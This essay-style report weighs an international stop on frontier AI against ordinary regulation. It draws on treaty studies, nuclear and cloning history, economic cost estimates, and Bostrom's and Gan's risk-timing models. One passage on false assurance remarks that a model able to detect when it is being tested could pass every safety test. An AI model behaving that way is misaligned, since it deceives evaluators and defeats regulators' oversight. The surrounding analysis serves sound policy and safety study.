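Scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997. No one has produced a confirmed human clone since then, although no worldwide treaty forbids human cloning. Many countries passed their own bans, and the United Nations adopted a nonbinding declaration in 2005.

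Nearly all governments opposed cloning babies, but negotiations on a treaty failed because some also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research. A ban on superintelligence could fail in the same way if other restrictions were added to it, because more governments would find something to reject.

Human cloning was easy to give up because it offered little benefit. Dolly the sheep was the only live birth from 277 attempts, so trying this with people would have been dangerous and repugnant. Few parents wanted a clone, and cloning had no military use. The case shows that scientists and governments can leave a possible technology alone, but it is weak evidence about whether they would do the same with AI, which companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars to develop.

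American nuclear power is a closer commercial comparison. Utilities cancelled more than 100 planned reactors, and after 1978 federal regulators approved no new reactor for construction until 2012, when they approved four. Two of them, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, began operating in 2023 and 2024 and cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. The owners of the other two, in South Carolina, abandoned them half-built in 2017.

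*Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, cites nuclear power as evidence that societies can hold back a technology. Its authors want a halt to AI but regret what happened to nuclear power, an industry they think onerous rules essentially destroyed. Regulation was only one cause of the industry's decline. Electricity demand grew more slowly than expected, interest rates were high, and utilities were already cancelling orders before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979.

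American nuclear power also shows that licensing can nearly halt an industry without a ban. Delays would matter more for AI, because a model would be obsolete after ten years, while a reactor may still be worth finishing. A slow licensing office could therefore stop frontier AI in one country even if it eventually approved every application. But a national licensing system would not stop AI development abroad, just as American rules did not stop France or China from building reactors.

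### Do most treaties work?

The broadest study of whether international treaties work found that most don't. The researchers searched about 24,000 records and found 224 studies that measured the effects of treaties between more than two countries. They combined the results of the 82 that gave enough detail, which covered 53 treaties. According to a summary by Poirier and Hoffman, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, only treaties on trade and finance consistently had the intended effects. Treaties on security, human rights, the environment, humanitarian problems and the sea had no measurable benefit overall.

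Outside trade and finance, the only design feature that seemed to help treaties was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency did not seem to help. Poirier adds in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that treaties did better when few countries negotiated them, perhaps fewer than five. These findings favour a small agreement with penalties, like MIRI's draft, over a worldwide declaration or a network of auditors with no power to punish.

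The study has serious limits as a guide to AI, though:

- It left out treaties between two countries, and so all the American–Soviet arms limits.
- The researchers converted each result to a Z-statistic, which shows how clearly an effect stands out from chance, not how large it is.
- A treaty with no measurable effect may still have worked. If nearly every country joins, as with the Montreal Protocol, there are few non-members to compare with the members.
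- Governments may accept penalties mainly in treaties they already intend to obey. Adding penalties to other treaties might then achieve less than the study suggests.

### Do treaties change what countries do?

Countries may join only the treaties they would have followed anyway, in which case a high rate of compliance would prove very little about a treaty's effect. Chilton and Tingley (2013) credit the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom with the best-known statement of this problem. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, raised the same problem about a treaty on international finance. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can attract countries already inclined to obey and still restrain them later.

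Scholars have had the same argument about the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* sets out the sceptics' case that countries joined because they had little interest in the bomb. Of 13 statistical studies, six found less proliferation among members, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship.

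The best study of whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) curbs the spread of nuclear weapons compares members with non-members that seemed about equally likely to join. According to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, Fuhrmann and Lupu put the yearly chance that a country pursues nuclear weapons at 6.65% outside the treaty and 1.14% inside it. At those rates, about 75% of non-members but only 20% of members would pursue them within 20 years. The estimate could be wrong, because governments hide their interest in nuclear weapons and researchers can't fully allow for that.

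A broader objection is that countries keep treaties only as far as power and self-interest lead them to. North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and later built a bomb. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. A government asked to destroy its AI chips in return for a promise would remember this.

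One defense of treaties is that domestic laws also depend on enforcement, and they still count as laws when some people break them. North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb 21 years after joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and inspectors had found discrepancies in its declarations as early as 1992. The treaty gave other governments a warning and may have delayed the bomb, though technical difficulties could explain some of the delay.

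The comparison with domestic law works less well for the strongest countries. A government is normally much more powerful than the people it punishes, but no international authority is more powerful than the United States or China. Scharre and Lamberth find that a treaty's legal status has little or no effect on whether countries obey it, and that fear of retaliation in kind matters much more. Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against a country that could retaliate with gas.

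Under an AI treaty, retaliation in kind would mean resuming development. That threat works only if the country that kept its promise can catch up before the cheater gains a decisive lead, so it depends on early detection and a long breakout time.

### Does history favour a simple ban on AI?

Earlier bans are only a partial guide to AI. A simple rule is easier to explain and makes violations more obvious, but a simple ban on AI is hard to write. Scharre and Lamberth point out that "no AI" is much less clear than "no gas". They compare a ban on AI to a nineteenth-century promise to fight without any industrial technology.

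Narrower rules have weaknesses too. Scharre and Lamberth find that bans on new weapons last longer when they focus on the intended purpose rather than on technical details that may change. In 1899 several countries banned projectiles that spread poison gas, and in 1915 Germany released gas from canisters instead. Developers could similarly get around a limit on training compute by improving a model after training. The rule "no superintelligence" is based on purpose, which inspectors cannot observe. "No advanced AI chips" comes closest to "no gas", although governments would still have to decide which chips count as advanced.

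Three factors explain the outcomes of these cases better than simplicity does: how well countries could check on each other, how many had to agree, and how much they gave up. The simplest ban, on biological weapons, allowed the largest deception, while the complicated Montreal Protocol ended a profitable business. Under Krueger's plan, countries could check on each other well once inspectors had found the existing chips, and the plan might need only a few countries to begin. But those countries would have to give up much more than the CFC makers did. None of these cases involved governments jointly giving up a technology they expected to bring both decisive military power and enormous profits.

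## What would a stop cost, and what new dangers would it create?

How much people would lose from a stop depends first on whether they keep the AI they already have. MIRI's draft treaty would leave today's models running and forbid most better ones, so the main loss would be future progress. David Krueger's plan would also remove the chips that run today's models.

### What would users and investors lose?

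Economists can estimate what chatbots are worth to users by asking users how much money they would want in return for giving them up. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American adults this in March 2026 for *What is Generative AI Worth?* The average user wanted $124.50 to go without AI chatbots for a month, but the median user wanted only $11.40, so a small group of enthusiasts accounts for most of the value. With 115 million adult users, that average comes to about $172 billion a year. An update from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion, up from $116 billion a year earlier.

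Krueger's plan would give up nearly all of this, along with the gains to businesses and to users in other countries, which the figure leaves out. A freeze on training would preserve it. The total might keep growing for a while, because growth between March and July came from new users, while the average user valued the tools slightly less than before.

Stopping AI would also cut short an investment boom. In *Financing the AI Buildout*, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) projects that Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet will invest more than $800 billion in 2026, about twice as much as in 2025 and more than their operations bring in. He estimates that building the expected American data centres will cost $10.3 trillion between 2025 and 2032, or about 3.6% of GDP a year, a larger share than any of the great canal, railway or highway booms took. Klein (2026) reports in *The Changing Shape of the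 U.S. AI Capex Boom* that spending on computers, telecoms equipment and data-centre buildings had already reached 2.5% of GDP in the third quarter of 2026, roughly double its average from 2009 to 2024.

Companies have not yet spent most of the $10.3 trillion, and after a stop they could put that money, electricity and labour to other uses. The losses would come from what they have already built. About two-thirds of the cost of a typical training campus is computing equipment, which Krueger's plan would scrap. Under MIRI's draft the chips could keep earning money, but perhaps not enough to repay loans made in expectation of rapid growth. Van Nieuwerburgh warns that companies increasingly finance data centres through leases, private credit and separate legal entities, which makes it hard to see who would bear the losses.

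The IMF's *Global Economy Shakes Off Tariff Shock Amid Tech-Driven Boom* (2026) estimates that a moderate fall in AI share prices, together with tighter credit, would cut global growth by 0.4%, or roughly half a trillion dollars of output. An abrupt treaty would probably do more damage. The timing would matter too, since in July the IMF credited AI investment with cushioning the world economy against the effects of war in the Middle East, as Asoodani (2026) reported in *AI investment cushions global economy against war shocks, says IMF*.

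The longer-term loss is harder to estimate. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*, the IMF expects AI to add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points to global growth each year over the medium term. If a stop prevented all of that growth for ten years, the world economy would end up 1% to 8% smaller than it would otherwise have been. But the range depends partly on how fast people adopt AI, and under a freeze on training they could still adopt existing models.

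These sums are small beside the value that governments place on lives. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than GDP per person, which is about $86,000 (Stanford GSB, 2026). At that valuation, losing the whole $183 billion a year would be worthwhile if it cut each American's yearly risk of death by about 0.005 percentage points. Jones also points out that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid pandemic to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

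Jones studies spending to reduce the risk, not a stop, and the result depends on whether the spending works. Officials also derive the $10 million figure from small risks to individuals, so it may be a poor guide to the value of preventing everyone's death. Still, economic loss alone is a weak argument against a stop that would prevent a catastrophe, and the lives that better AI might save are a much stronger one.

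### How many lives could a delay cost?

About 60 million people die each year out of a world population of about 8.2 billion, or 0.73%. Suppose advanced AI would prevent all of those deaths as soon as it arrived. A year's delay would then lead to the deaths of 0.73% of the people alive today. Extinction would kill everyone, so lowering its probability by one percentage point saves 82 million people on average. For people now alive, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it cuts the chance of extinction by more than about 0.73 percentage points. A ten-year stop would have to cut it by about seven points, which is impossible if the risk is only 5% to begin with.

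The result changes a good deal with the assumptions. The numbers in the left-hand column are invented:

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent every death | 0.73 percentage points |
| AI would prevent one death in ten | 0.07 |
| AI would give each person it saved 10 more years, while extinction would cost the average person 40 | 0.18 |
| AI would prevent every death, but extinction would also prevent 100 billion future lives | 0.06 |

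Preventing every death is an extreme assumption. Dario Amodei hopes for a century of scientific progress in a decade, a vision the mathematician Olle Häggström discusses in *Full speed ahead!*, but even that might leave many diseases uncured. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) expects systems just short of human-level general AI to reduce deaths only slowly, because new treatments must go through clinical trials and then reach people around the world. A slow start doesn't make delay less harmful, however, because delay pushes back every later stage too. MIRI's draft would reduce the harm by exempting medical AI that doesn't advance general abilities.

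A commenter on *Guys I might be an e/acc*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that even a delay that did nothing to reduce the risk would let people live longer before the catastrophe. Suppose the risk is 20% with or without a year's delay. The delay gives 8.2 billion people a 20% chance of an extra year, worth about 1.6 billion years of life. But 60 million people lose an 80% chance of being saved by AI. The gain and the loss are equal if AI would have given each person it saved about 34 more years. So a delay without any progress on safety would be worthwhile if AI would extend lives only modestly, but not if it would extend them by centuries.

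### How long would it be worth waiting?

Bostrom expects a successful superintelligence to extend lives by centuries, and he compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die. In his simplest model, the average person has 40 years left to live, and a successful superintelligence would keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, raising life expectancy to 1,400 years. If the alternative is never to build it, launching at once increases life expectancy as long as the risk of killing everyone is below 97%. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the risk must be below 33%.

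Governments can also wait while researchers reduce the risk. A table in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delay for people alive today, depending on the starting risk and on how much of the remaining risk researchers remove each year:

| Starting risk | 1% removed a year | 10% removed a year | 50% removed a year | 90% removed a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
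| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

Delays are longest when research moves at a moderate pace or when the risk is very high. A long wait is unnecessary if research is fast, and waiting is often pointless if it is very slow.

These delays are probably too short. To match an average of 40 remaining years, Bostrom assumes that 2.5% of people die every year, more than three times the actual 0.73%. In his model, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after launch and r is the rate at which the risk falls. With a 2.5% death rate and 10% of the risk removed each year, this threshold is 18.6%, which takes eight months to reach from 20%. With a death rate of 0.73%, the threshold is 5.9%,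 which takes almost 12 years. Twelve years is somewhat too long, because people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age, but the delay should still be years rather than months.

Bostrom also thinks a short pause is most useful after developers have built a powerful system and before they release it, because researchers could then study the system itself. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, before anyone has built a dangerous model. Bostrom's timing would require a company to leave its most valuable product unused while competitors caught up.

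His calculations count only people alive today. In 2003 he took future generations into account and found that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. Häggström criticises him for leaving those generations out this time and for ignoring what people want. Häggström argues that most people would not accept a large risk of an AI apocalypse in return for a chance to live for a thousand years, and that developers should first have the consent of "a solid majority of the world's population". Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, instead bases the case for speed largely on medicine and prosperity for the billions now living.

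Even people alive today have different interests. An 80-year-old has much more to gain from an early launch than a 20-year-old, who has more time to wait for safer technology. In a simpler model from 2021, Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, humanity could rationally accept a risk of a few per cent, but people concerned only with their own survival should accept even more. Developers might therefore take larger risks than the public would want, even if they feared death as much as anyone else.

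The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers the effects of a delay at an AI company that divides its computing power between customers, more capable models and safety research. In the scenario, which uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, a company at full speed takes 18 months to get from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If the company first spends a year only on safety research, then develops its models on the same 18-month schedule while putting all its spare computing power into safety, the chance falls to 8%. Customers get nothing for 30 months, but over five years they lose only 13% of the value of the company's services, because computing power doubles every six months and most of the value comes later.

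That 8% already assumes that safety research is about a third less productive than the scenario's best guess. If it is only half as productive, no policy can keep both the risk and the delay within the limits Gan sets. If safety research achieves nothing, a rule that merely slows development adds about five percentage points to the risk, because dangerous models stay in use for longer. Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of a catastrophe, so neither Gan nor Bostrom can say how long a real stop should last.

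### More power for governments

To enforce a stop, governments would need to know who owns large numbers of chips and, under MIRI's draft, what thousands of researchers are working on. Bostrom says one way a pause could backfire is that a strong control apparatus might push the world toward totalitarianism. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse such an apparatus. They propose limiting the danger with narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control by several countries, and they note that the United States already inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research.

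They also argue that the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its makers, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in the world. This is a serious danger, but the argument is weaker if, as they also believe, nobody is on track to make a superintelligence obedient. In that case, racing to build one threatens everyone's survival more than it threatens to put a few people in charge.

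Neither reply would help a scientist whose government used the treaty as an excuse to silence critics. Removing the chips should require less surveillance of ordinary researchers than permanently banning their work would. Waiting could make the problem worse, since governments would be tempted to monitor far more people once cheaper computers could train dangerous models.

### Secret projects and careless developers

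An exemption for national security would move AI work from companies to armed forces. Bostrom fears this would lead to more destructive uses, less democratic oversight, a greater risk of coups and perhaps less competent safety work. MIRI's draft has no such exemption, but generals in both countries would resist the inspections it requires.

Supporters of a stop can reply that armed forces will want powerful AI anyway, and that a secret project would have no paying customers. Five companies are investing $800 billion this year, which is not far below the whole American military budget. A government could fund a smaller project, but it would struggle to match that sum in secret. This is a good reason to expect slower progress, but the work might be no safer, because outsiders would have little chance of spotting a mistake.

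A stop could also send work to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries. This is a strong objection to a national ban but a weaker one to a treaty that controls chips, because careless developers need chips just as much. Today's leading developers also don't set a very high standard of care, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

### Safety research without new models

Researchers may learn more from powerful models than from weak ones. Bostrom expects a burst of progress when they can examine a real human-level system, and Amodei argues that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. A stop would keep researchers from studying the models that ultimately matter, and they might spend years on methods that fail on stronger systems.

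The size of this loss also depends on the design of the stop. Under MIRI's draft, researchers could still examine existing frontier models, use them as assistants and run safety evaluations, though limits on training would rule out some experiments. Under Krueger's plan, they would lose most of the chips they need. Gan's year of intensive safety research would be impossible, because it would use a frontier laboratory's entire computing power.

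Testing a safety method on a dangerous model could do serious harm if the method failed. But if researchers ran out of useful work on existing models, a longer stop would lead to more deaths without reducing the risk. Raising the limit in small steps as safety milestones are met would guard against this.

### A stop that comes too early or never ends

Bostrom worries that if a pause came before the public saw any reason for it, people would conclude it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when they needed to. A recession caused by the pause could also make people more hostile to one another, as they fought over a fixed stock of wealth.

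He also fears that a temporary moratorium could become permanent. This could easily happen under a treaty that lets either the United States or China block development from resuming. Some officials' jobs would depend on the stop, while the companies that wanted to end it would have shrunk or closed. American regulators approved no new nuclear reactors for decades, even though no law required them to stop.

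The usual reply is that governments can lift a ban but nobody can undo extinction. This is true for humanity as a whole, but lifting a ban would not help the people who had died while it was in force. At the present rate, three billion people would die during a 50-year stop. If AI could have prevented even a tenth of those deaths, 300 million people would have died because of the stop. Regular votes on whether to continue would make a permanent stop less likely, but they would also give impatient governments regular chances to leave.

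### What does ordinary regulation cost?

Regulatory paperwork is a minor expense for a leading laboratory. Van Nieuwerburgh puts the cost of a 200-megawatt training campus at $8.2 billion, so a $100 million safety case would add just over 1%. The same sum would ruin a start-up, so strict rules can leave only a few companies with the most powerful AI, even if nobody intends it.

Regulation can also lead to deaths by delaying AI progress. If licensing delayed progress by 90 days, and AI would have prevented every death in that time, licensing would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 0.18 percentage points to be worthwhile. Bostrom warns that badly designed rules could slow useful applications and add bureaucracy without reducing the real danger.

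False assurance may do more harm than either. Bostrom models a test in which a system's chance of failing equals its true risk of causing a catastrophe. A system with a 20% risk would have an 80% chance of passing one such test and a 51% chance of passing three independent ones. A regulator who relied on the results could approve it in good faith. Real tests may be better or worse, and a model that can detect when it is being tested could pass every time.

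Some risk would remain even if companies obeyed the rules and the tests were accurate. Gan cites a proposal by the AI Futures Project to cap each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe at 1% a month. A company that stayed at that limit for 30 months would have a 26% chance of causing one, and with five such companies, the chance that at least one would do so is about 78%. Companies might stay well below the limit, but a regulator who sets a monthly cap also needs to limit the total risk.

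The costs of a stop and of ordinary regulation compare as follows:

| | Stop that keeps existing models | Stop that removes the chips | Ordinary regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main cost | Better models and the lives they might save; losses for investors | The same, plus most AI services now in use | Compliance work, some delay, and an advantage for large firms |
| Reversibility | Companies could resume within months if governments agreed | Rebuilding could take a decade or more | Legislators can change the rules, but nobody can recall a model that has escaped or spread |
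| If the policy fails | A cheater could build a dangerous system with little warning | A cheater would need hidden chips or years to rebuild | An approved model could cause a catastrophe |
| If the danger was small | People die whom better AI could have saved | The same, probably for longer | Some benefits arrive late |
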